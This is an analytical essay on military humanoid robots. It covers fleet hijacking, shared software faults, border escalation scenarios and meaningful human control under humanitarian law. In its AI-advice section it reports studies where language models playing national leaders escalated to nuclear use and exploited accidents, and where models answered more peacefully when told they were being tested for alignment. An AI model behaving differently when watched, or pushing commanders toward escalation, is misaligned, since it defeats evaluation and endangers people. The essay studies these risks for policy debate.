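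IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, including two humanoids, that could let an attack spread from one robot to the next by itself. The company said it had completed most of the fixes, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more flaws in August 2026. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, trace part of the problem to ordinary networked software such as Linux and warn that an attack on one component can cascade to others.

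### RAND's warning about hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND consider hijacking on a much larger scale. They write that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". In one of their scenarios, robots and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while self-driving vehicles keep emergency services out.

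Their worst cases depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and they acknowledge that experts disagree on when it will arrive. A cruder attack on an army would not need AGI. If a fleet of humanoids can already clear buildings, an attacker only has to change whom the robots treat as the enemy.

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the remedies as a pyramid. At the base, makers design robots to be safe, with software that keeps some functions running when others fail and guides a broken robot somewhere it can wait. The middle layer is security against hackers and people who physically tamper with the robot. At the top, governments act through liability, standards and bans.

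Their main design principle is that a robot should have only the capabilities its job requires. A robot that doesn't need to handle objects should have no arms, and one with a simple task should not carry a powerful computer. This matters because security will sometimes fail, and a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest keeping AGI out of the software that controls a robot, and installing updates only by cable while the robot is at rest at an authorised station.

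They are most troubled by robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI. The robot on the landing largely fits this description, apart from the AGI. They say governments might need to ban such robots in some sensitive settings or regulate them carefully. They would ban the production and sale of armed versions for civilians, even if armed forces could still have them.

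They admit that most, if not all, of these restrictions would have an economic cost, because the capabilities an attacker would exploit are the same ones that make a robot useful. Bans would also be hard to enforce, and a manufacturer could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

The paper excludes robots that an enemy state builds and sends into battle, so its argument applies only partly to war. It applies well when someone else takes control of an army's own humanoids, but it is of little help against enemy humanoids that are following orders, because American design rules would not bind the enemy's factories. An army that is buying humanoids for their versatility is also harder to persuade to accept specialised designs.

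Updating by cable suits an army better than a household, because an army can order its robots back to a depot. But a robot in the field would keep a known flaw until it returned, perhaps for days.

### Independent and shared faults

One shared flaw can also make many machines in a fleet fail at the same time, without any action by an enemy. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and an average fault rate does not measure the risk of it.

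Suppose an army has 1,000 humanoids, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious fault on any given day. The average is:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 fault a day

If each of 1,000 robots has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault on any given day, and the faults are independent, like worn joints or cracked cameras, the fleet has no faults on about 37 per cent of days (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). More than five robots have faults on only about one day in 1,700. An army with five spare robots would almost always have a full fleet, assuming it could repair the broken ones overnight.

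If the fault is in software that every robot runs, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day it disables or misdirects all 1,000 robots. The average is still one affected robot a day, but spares of the same type would fail with the rest.

The shared fault is also harder to discover. Over two years, about 730 faults would occur in a fleet where they are independent, and mechanics would learn a lot from the repairs. In a fleet with the shared fault, there is a 48 per cent chance that it never appears in that time (0.999⁷³⁰). If it doesn't, commanders would have good reason to think this fleet the more reliable one.

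Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and some have already stopped together. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, trapping passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. The police attributed the outage to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), but that description doesn't identify what failed.

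In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*. Starlink connects boats from at least two makers in the Navy's drone programme, so buying boats from several suppliers would not remove the dependence on a single network. In tests that April, the Navy had also had trouble controlling several vehicles at once over Starlink, which suggests that a larger fleet can cause its shared link to fail.

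Both events left machines standing still or adrift, but misdirected weapons would be worse. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons turn on their own side because of a hack, a software error or an unexpected situation. He argues that human soldiers give an army some protection against this, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

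That protection is weaker when the operators all rely on the same machine, as the Patriot operators did when they mistook an American jet for a missile. If 1,000 humanoids labelled a common work jacket as a uniform, many of their operators would probably approve the same wrong shots. Some would still notice the error, and if the robots needed approval before firing, each of those operators could at least stop one robot.

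### Signed updates

The maker signs an update with a secret key, which produces a digital signature that matches only that exact version of the software. The robot checks the signature before installing the update and rejects altered software. Signing is cheap and protects the whole fleet against outsiders who tamper with an update on its way. It does not protect against a mistake in a genuine update, a dishonest employee or a stolen key.

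A Russian case shows how much can depend on the system that distributes updates. In July 2025, hackers breached the servers that deliver "1001", firmware (a device's built-in software) that adapts civilian drones for military use. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the hackers put false messages on operators' terminals and disabled the system. The developers claimed about 200,000 drones had received the firmware by March 2025. They said the hackers had not altered it, and according to Tufts University, the developers later checked the versions installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. Only the developers have vouched for this. Digital signatures would help operators recognise altered firmware after such a breach, but would not restore the servers.

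An army could also release each update in stages, for example to 50 robots for a week before the other 950. This would catch faults that appear quickly but miss one that appears only on a certain date or in smoke. The army would also have to skip the wait when an update fixed a security flaw that the enemy was already using.

### Varied software

Running different software on different groups of robots should prevent one flaw from reaching the whole fleet. Suppose an army splits 1,000 humanoids into four groups of 250 with unrelated software, and each group has a 0.1 per cent daily chance of a fault that hits all its members. All four groups would fail on the same day about once in a trillion days. But at least one group would fail on about four days in 1,000, compared with one day in 1,000 if the whole fleet shared software with the same chance of a fault. For supply robots this is a clear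 improvement, because the army would still have three-quarters of its fleet when one group failed. For armed robots the benefit is doubtful, because having 250 robots aim at the wrong targets four times as often is hardly better than having all 1,000 do so once.

Unrelated software is also hard to find. Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs look very different, but they all use firmware derived from the same code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. AI models may also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An army that bought the four best models might therefore get less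 variety than it expected.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers can overstate the variety in a system, and recommends measuring how similarly the models behave. Both studies concern language models, and robots' errors in vision or movement may be less alike from one model to another. Each model would also need its own trials, so an army that needed 30,000 failure-free missions to test one model would need 120,000 to test four. For most armies, the money for those extra trials would probably do more good elsewhere.

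### Hardware limits on weapons

Hardware limits work whatever the cause of the fault. Scharre notes that a failing autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A thousand humanoids could fire 30,000 rounds if each carried 30, but only 5,000 if each carried five. The Department of Defense guide recommends loading and energising weapons as late as possible, and keeping safety-critical software physically separate from the rest. If soldiers have to unlock each rifle with a physical key before a mission, and only 50 of the 1,000 robots are on armed missions that day, a bad update can misdirect all of the robots but only those 50 can fire.

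Barez similarly recommends that civilian robots have layers of safety that do not depend on the AI being right. But if one electronic code opens every lock, the locks become another shared weakness. An emergency stop for the whole fleet has the same problem, because an enemy who obtained its code could halt every robot during a battle.

Mechanical keys and small magazines are the best of these defences for armed robots. They cost little, and a remote attacker cannot change them. But they make the robots less effective in a long firefight, and they do not stop the robots from doing damage with their hands.

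### Finding out what happened

After a mass failure, an army has to decide when to trust its robots again. The Department of Defense guide recommends treating an uncrewed system as unsafe until somebody can verify that it is in a safe state. If each check took half an hour, checking 1,000 humanoids would take 500 hours of work.

Commanders also need to know who or what caused the failure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else. Many thought current capabilities would not be enough to respond.

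An officer whose humanoids started shooting at their own side would have only minutes to make a similar judgement. If a faulty update caused the shooting, the status reports on the officer's screen might still be accurate, but a hacker could have forged them. A log that the robot's software cannot alter would help investigators later, but it probably wouldn't help the officer during the incident.

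## How robots could start or widen a conflict

If humanoids mistakenly fire on people from a neighbouring state, that state's officers have to judge what happened without the robots' logs, and they may decide the shots were a deliberate attack.

Military robots could start or widen a conflict in four ways. One side may mistake an accident for an attack. Leaders may use force more readily when none of their own soldiers can die. Two sides' machines may react to each other faster than commanders can follow. And commanders who ask an AI model what to do next may get advice that favours harsher moves. All four could also happen with flying drones or wheeled vehicles. Much of the evidence comes from wargames, in which people or AI models play out an invented crisis, and none of the games described here tested humanoids.

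### An incident on a disputed border

Suppose two states, North and South, both claim a valley. Each has replaced its border guards there with four armed humanoids and a drone. An operator on each side watches them from several kilometres away. An incident happens on a foggy night.

| Time | What happens | Who could still halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Both governments send robots because no soldiers will be at risk, and allow them to return fire without approval | Ministers, by requiring approval for every shot or keeping the robots away from the line |
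| 0 seconds | A northern robot misjudges its position and walks 30 metres into southern territory | The northern operator, by noticing the error on the map |
| 40 seconds | A southern robot detects an armed figure and asks to fire a warning shot | The southern operator, by refusing |
| 45 seconds | The southern robot fires, and the northern robots classify the shot as an attack | Nobody, for the next few seconds |
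| 47 seconds | The northern robots return fire, the southern robots respond, and a stray bullet kills a farmer | Both operators, but only after the first volleys |
| 2 minutes | Drones send the robots' positions to artillery on both sides | The battery commanders, if the guns need a human order |
| 10 minutes | An AI model at southern headquarters recommends shelling the northern battery | The southern commander |
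| 30 minutes | Both governments learn of the fighting | Ministers, by telephone |

The times in this example are invented. The operators cannot intervene in time after the warning shot because stopping a robot takes about 3.5 seconds, as on the landing, and the northern robots fire after 2 seconds. They may also misjudge the scene before the warning shot. Remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even with a working link, according to a Breaking Defense account of a wargame about uncrewed forces in the South China Sea.

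The farmer can be killed within seconds, but a war takes longer to start. The incident becomes much more dangerous once the artillery starts firing, and people have time to intervene before then unless the armies have automated the guns as well. The best opportunity to prevent escalation comes months earlier, when the armies decide what orders to give the robots. If the northern robots had been ordered to hold their fire, North might have lost a robot, and the two governments would have been arguing about its loss.

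### Losing a machine and losing a crew

A dispute over a destroyed robot would probably not lead to fighting. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether having a crew on board changes how people respond when an aircraft is shot down. Twenty-eight people with military experience, divided into seven teams, had 30 minutes to plan a response to a missile attack by a fictional state, Katunia. The missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for three it was a plane whose crew of four had died.

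All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whether or not they had lost a crew, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while the consensus was "We are not going to war over a Predator" on a team that had lost a drone.

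Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. This suggests that officers see an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if nobody dies.

The participants were American and mostly military. They did not play against an opposing team, so the games show a first response but not what Katunia would have done next. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them.

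The result probably applies to a humanoid that an enemy destroys in an empty valley. A Phantom reportedly costs far less than a Predator, which costs just over 4 million dollars, so its owner would have even less reason to retaliate. But the games involved an aircraft flying where nobody else could be hit, while in the North and South scenario a farmer is killed. South would be angry about the death of its citizen, however calmly North took the loss of its robots.

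### More clashes, each less dangerous

The same restraint could encourage more attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, participants were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they thought retaliation was unlikely. Leaders may also take more risks with machines than with people. Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's Pardee School's account of a talk about his book.

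Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes war politically easier. They expect this to make small clashes between equal powers more likely and to give a strong state less reason to hesitate before invading a weak one. They think better engineering would not help, because more capable weapons let a government risk fewer soldiers. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, told TIME that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war".

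Whether robots make war more or less likely overall depends on two numbers: how many clashes there are, and how often a clash grows into a war. Suppose human patrols on a border have 4 clashes a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. If the clashes are independent, the chance of war in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 per cent

If robots reduce the chance per clash to 1 per cent but the number of clashes rises to 20, the chance of war is almost unchanged:

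1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

With 40 clashes it would be about 33 per cent. Nobody has measured these numbers for ground robots. Lin-Greenberg's main experiment suggests that the chance per clash would fall. He also cites research in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. This supports Simmons-Edler and colleagues' argument that there would be more clashes, but does not show how many more.

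### An accident that looks like an attack

A government can respond calmly to a mistake only if it recognises the mistake. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. According to Lin-Greenberg, this nearly led to American strikes on the island's missile sites. President Kennedy said that the United States should attack the sites if they fired on more aircraft. He had time to wait for a second incident, which an automatic response would not have allowed.

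*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation that included accidental escalation. Three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Occasionally the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told the change was accidental. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the rival would now think them reckless.

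In two games, GPT-5.2 ended up in an all-out nuclear war that it had not chosen. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident turned each into a full exchange. An accident is worst when the intended action is already extreme, and armies can control how extreme that action is. A robot that fires by mistake while searching for a lost hiker does less political damage than one that fires by mistake during a show of force.

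Payne's games show how little a rival can infer about intent from a robot's actions alone. North could telephone South and blame the robot's navigation, but a government that had ordered a probing attack would offer the same excuse. The excuse would be even harder to believe if a shared fault had sent every northern patrol across the line at once. The games don't measure how often real robots would have accidents, because Payne wrote the accidents into the rules.

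### Reactions at machine speed

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews the fear of "flash wars", in which automated forces set each other off before anyone can intervene. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND explored the idea in a wargame, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In it, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance a China that dominated the region, and all four countries had autonomous systems.

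The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signalled resolve by changing how autonomously their systems operated. This is worrying because an army that lets its robots fire without approval removes the people who could stop an incident. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If a northern robot lowers its rifle and steps backwards, it may be withdrawing or looking for cover, and the southern robots would have to decide which.

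The game was exploratory and set up to examine escalation at machine speed, so the players may have been expecting it. The game makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how likely it is. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate RAND experiment with remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, which are closer to humanoids. That experiment examined how the vehicles performed in small battles, so it provides little evidence about whether a battle would spread.

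Two humanoid patrols can destroy each other in seconds, but they would need hours to walk to the next town. Their firefight could become a flash war only if the drones, artillery and air defences around them also reacted automatically. An army that keeps a person in charge of its longer-range weapons therefore removes much of this risk, even if its patrols fire by themselves.

### AI advice to commanders

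The person in charge of the artillery may be consulting an AI. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that developers are already building tools to help senior American officials plan for crises and choose courses of action.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, each of which played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 possible actions. Every model escalated at first, even when the game began peacefully, and all were prone to sudden jumps in escalation, some involving nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on human feedback.

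Elbaum and Panter then repeated the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and it took no nuclear actions. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The result is useful, but it comes from ten runs per setting on one model, and some escalation remained.

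*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared how AI models and 107 national security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was presented.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's own games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of other differences between the scenarios. Still, a southern commander who thinks the northern guns will fire in ten minutes also has a deadline, and would probably tell the AI about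 it.

Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His games had winners and losers, and some instructions encouraged boldness, for example by warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that plays to win such a game might give more cautious advice to a real headquarters.

A larger test with newer models found less willingness to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. When he added one sentence saying this was a test of alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, with a drop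 for all 20 models.

An army that announces its safety test in this way could therefore buy an adviser that is more warlike in use than in the test. Without the added sentence, the chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than any other factor, including civilian deaths, so intelligence that overstates how easy a victory would be could lead to overconfident advice.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes such models to escalate. Small changes in wording can shift the results considerably, so the results are not a good estimate of how a particular headquarters' AI adviser would behave.

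In the simulations, the models' choices also took effect without a commander's approval. A real officer could reject an AI's recommendation to shell the northern battery, but might not, since Kahn and colleagues found that even trained cadets sometimes switch to an AI's wrong answer. The simulations show little about how a robot on patrol would act, because the language models in them played presidents. But an aggressive AI adviser could widen the conflict in the valley even if every robot there behaved perfectly.

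### Would robot armies deter each other?

The Independent (Uganda) reports that LeBlanc, Foundation's co-founder, argues that giant armies of humanoids will eventually cancel out each side's advantage, much like nuclear deterrents, and greatly reduce the risk of escalation. He says that if machines did fight each other, war would become an economic contest, which he thinks would be "all for the better".

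Some evidence supports his view. Wong and colleagues found that allies and enemies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment. Payne cites experiments suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. Reduced human control also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, however. A nuclear arsenal deters because its owner could still devastate the attacker after a surprise attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers will fundamentally depend on this ability to strike back. A robot army poses no comparable threat if an enemy that fights it would lose only robots.

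LeBlanc also cannot easily claim both benefits of using expendable robots. If a government reacts little when it loses a robot, its rival has less to fear from attacking one. In an earlier wargame that Lin-Greenberg described, some participants chose a crewed B-2 bomber over an uncrewed version because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams wanted to send both versions. Wong and colleagues likewise concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

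Robot armies would also cancel each other out only if both sides could see that they were equal. Satellite images can show how many tanks a state has, but not how many of its humanoids have software good enough to fight. Kavanagh told TIME that the lack of transparency between the two sides was a further concern. A state that thought it had found a flaw in the enemy's robots would have a reason to attack before the enemy fixed it.

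Collin Otis, co-founder of Scout AI, predicts wars between uncrewed systems in which one side clearly wins and the other surrenders to spare its people. Unlike LeBlanc, he does not expect the armies to cancel each other out. His prediction assumes that governments will surrender once they have lost their machines. The war in Ukraine had killed some 350,000 people by early 2026, by TIME's count, yet neither side had surrendered.

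### What humanoids add

Most of these risks apply to any autonomous weapon. A missile battery can react faster than a humanoid, and a drone puts no pilot at risk. Humanoids would make a difference mainly because they resemble people and could work among them, doing jobs that armies still leave to soldiers.

LeBlanc thinks a humanoid's human-like heat signature could be an advantage because it could confuse enemy surveillance. On a tense border, it could also confuse people trying to avoid a war. The southern operator sees an armed figure in the fog and has to guess whether it is a soldier. If the operator assumes it is a robot and approves a shot, a soldier may die, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that North would then respond much more harshly. An army could reduce this risk by marking its humanoids or fitting them with a beacon, but that would make them easier targets.

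Working among civilians gives robots more chances to make a fatal mistake. TIME gives the example of a child running towards a soldier with open scissors. People can see at once that the child poses little threat, but a robot might not. LeBlanc says Foundation is in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about possible patrols on the US southern border. If a humanoid killed somebody from Mexico there, the robot's owner would have lost nothing, but the Mexican government would face a grieving family and an angry public.

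The most important difference between humanoids and drones may be that humanoids could occupy territory. Drones can bomb a town, but they cannot search its houses or staff its checkpoints, so a government that wants to hold the town has to send soldiers and accept that some will die. Humanoids that could do this work would remove one of the strongest reasons not to invade. Today's models fall over too often for that, and they would need to do much more than walk to hold a town.

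Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that human troops can make an occupation more humane and show a commitment to the rules of war. Soldiers have also committed atrocities during occupations, so robots would not necessarily treat residents worse. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that weaker sides who cannot inflict casualties on an army of machines may turn to terrorism against the occupier's civilians at home, and they recommend requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. An army that followed this advice would give up much of the protection for its soldiers that LeBlanc is offering.

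## What meaningful human control requires

Keeping soldiers on the battlefield beside humanoids, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend, would not ensure that anyone controlled the robots' shots. Campaigners and many diplomats ask for "meaningful human control", which broadly means that, for each use of force, people keep enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene. Few governments object to the idea, but governments disagree about how much control is enough and when people must exercise it.

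### Where the phrase came from

The British organisation Article 36 was an early promoter of the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2013 the British government told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that an aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors, without human authorisation, if its software properly applied the laws of war. The ministry thought the AI needed for this would probably exist in less than 15 years, or by about 2026.

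Article 36 argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a promise of "human control" rules out very little, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It proposed three requirements. The people responsible need information about the target area, the reason the weapon has singled out a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack, so one approval cannot cover a series of attacks that each need fresh thought.

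Control can also come from limits that a commander sets beforehand. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of artillery shells that search for their own targets. The commander chooses the area, and the shell hits the first object that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. If the area is small and the search short, the commander can find out whether anything else there has a warm engine, such as a tractor or a school bus. Article 36 also argues that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, has no meaningful control.

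Civilian standards already include demands like those campaigners make. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) notes that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision, deactivation, predictability and operating limits.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reports that Christof Heyns, a United Nations special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) reports that Denmark said all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and that by November 2015 nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

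Many people shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that the shorter phrase leaves it unclear whether people must control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. An officer who can stop a humanoid robot with a button arguably controls the weapon, even without having considered any of its shots.

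### Control or judgement

Some governments prefer other terms. The United States requires "appropriate judgment" by commanders and operators, according to Reuters. Britain considers weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a statement by British campaigners who complain that the policy lacks detail. Article 36's *UK government* reports that Britain had earlier called working definitions, including one of "human control", "an essential first step" for the UN talks.

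A government might prefer the looser wording, "appropriate judgement", because it lets the human role vary with the weapon and the place. When a naval gun is in automatic mode, nobody controls each shot, but the captain has judged that only missiles are likely to come from that direction. A strict rule requiring human control of every shot could make the gun useless.

A requirement for human judgement can be met before the robot enters the building, which is its drawback. An officer who decides that the second floor probably contains only fighters has exercised judgement, even if nobody can correct the robot afterwards. Control implies that somebody can still change what happens. In 2022 a group of 70 states avoided choosing between the terms by calling for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". For a humanoid among residents, "control" is the better word, because the facts that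 matter most will appear only once the robot is inside.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to turn "meaningful human control" into requirements that engineers could design for. They propose two necessary conditions.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that a machine's behaviour should change when the relevant facts or the relevant people's moral reasons change. They describe image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but was in fact detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky photographed in snow a wolf. A humanoid might likewise learn to recognise fighters by their body armour and then shoot a journalist who was wearing it.

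Testers can check whether a robot's decision to fire depends on the relevant facts. They can have an actor drop his rifle, which should make the robot hold its fire, and then repaint the room, which should make no difference. They don't need to understand the model's internal calculations to run this test, but they do have to think of the right things to change.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be present when the system fires. Drunk drivers who can no longer steer properly are still responsible for a crash because they chose to drink. Similarly, an officer who sends out a robot without learning its limits may be responsible for what it does an hour later.

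Scholars disagree about whether earlier decisions are enough for meaningful human control. Peter Asaro and others insist that somebody must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider, including whether the software can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators are trained.

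An attack can meet both conditions for meaningful human control and still be unlawful. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate robot to massacre a village can satisfy both. Meaningful human control then makes it easier to identify the culprit but doesn't protect the villagers.

### What the law requires of the user

Three principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. It protects civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and cancelling an attack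 that turns out to be unlawful.

People have to make these judgements, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The user of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will strike, so the ICRC argues that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, and that the user must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. States disagree about when an attack begins.

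Judging people is particularly hard. According to the ICRC, somebody who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains a protected civilian, while somebody who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft. The two could look identical on camera. Some states regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, and others only as a request to talk. A soldier bending to lay down his rifle may also move much like one about to shoulder it.

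The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians. The treaty would limit their range, duration and number of strikes, and require supervision and a way to switch them off.

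States have treated weapons aimed at people more strictly before. In 1997 states agreed to ban mines that a person sets off, but mines against vehicles remained legal. The ICRC adds that armies now use autonomous weapons mostly against objects, and that a ban works best before a weapon spreads. The chance for an early ban may be shrinking, because drones in Ukraine have attacked without a human in the loop when jammed.

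A humanoid that clears an inhabited building and fires without approval would violate almost every part of this proposal. If the robot needed a person's approval for each shot, it would not be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, so neither ban would apply. Meaningful human control would then depend largely on whether the operator really considered each shot.

### The order, the room and the shot

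A person can control the humanoid in the building at three points. When the robot fires, the human judgement behind the shot may be minutes old or only about a second old.

Suppose the officer in the street gives the order and allows the robot to fire for the next 10 minutes. Before giving the order, the officer can find out whether residents have left, have someone shout a warning, keep the robot to the second floor and limit its ammunition. Most of the precautions that IHL requires are easiest to take then. But if the robot shoots in the ninth minute, the officer's judgement may be out of date, because a gunman may have fled or a neighbour may have taken shelter on the landing since the order was given.

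The army could instead make the robot stop at each door and send pictures, so that an operator can decide whether it may enter and whether it may fire inside. The operator's judgement might then be 20 seconds old when the robot fires. An operator who saw a cot through a half-open door could forbid shooting in that room. This is much better than relying on the original order, but a fighter can surrender in far less than 20 seconds.

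When the operator must approve each shot, they consider one particular person. If the approval expires after a second, that judgement is at most about a second old when the robot fires. This arrangement comes closest to control over individual attacks, provided the operator can see why the robot has classified the person as armed. A clear picture of the person's hands would help more than a red box around their body. Without such information, the operator is only responding to a prompt.

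The earlier decisions are still needed even when an operator approves each shot. The operator may see a man with a rifle without knowing that a ceasefire has begun or that the family next door is still at home. If the link fails, the robot has only its original order to follow, and under the ICRC's proposal that order could never authorise it to shoot people. The proposal would also rule out an officer approving the shooting of every armed person in a tunnel before the robot went in.

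### Reviewing a machine that can pick up any weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires the treaty's parties to conduct a weapon review, which checks whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they must be able to predict how it will behave.

Reviewers approve a rifle on the assumption that a soldier will aim it. They don't review soldiers as weapons, and they may not need to review a humanoid that only carries crates. But if that humanoid picks up the rifle, the two together form a weapon that no one has reviewed.

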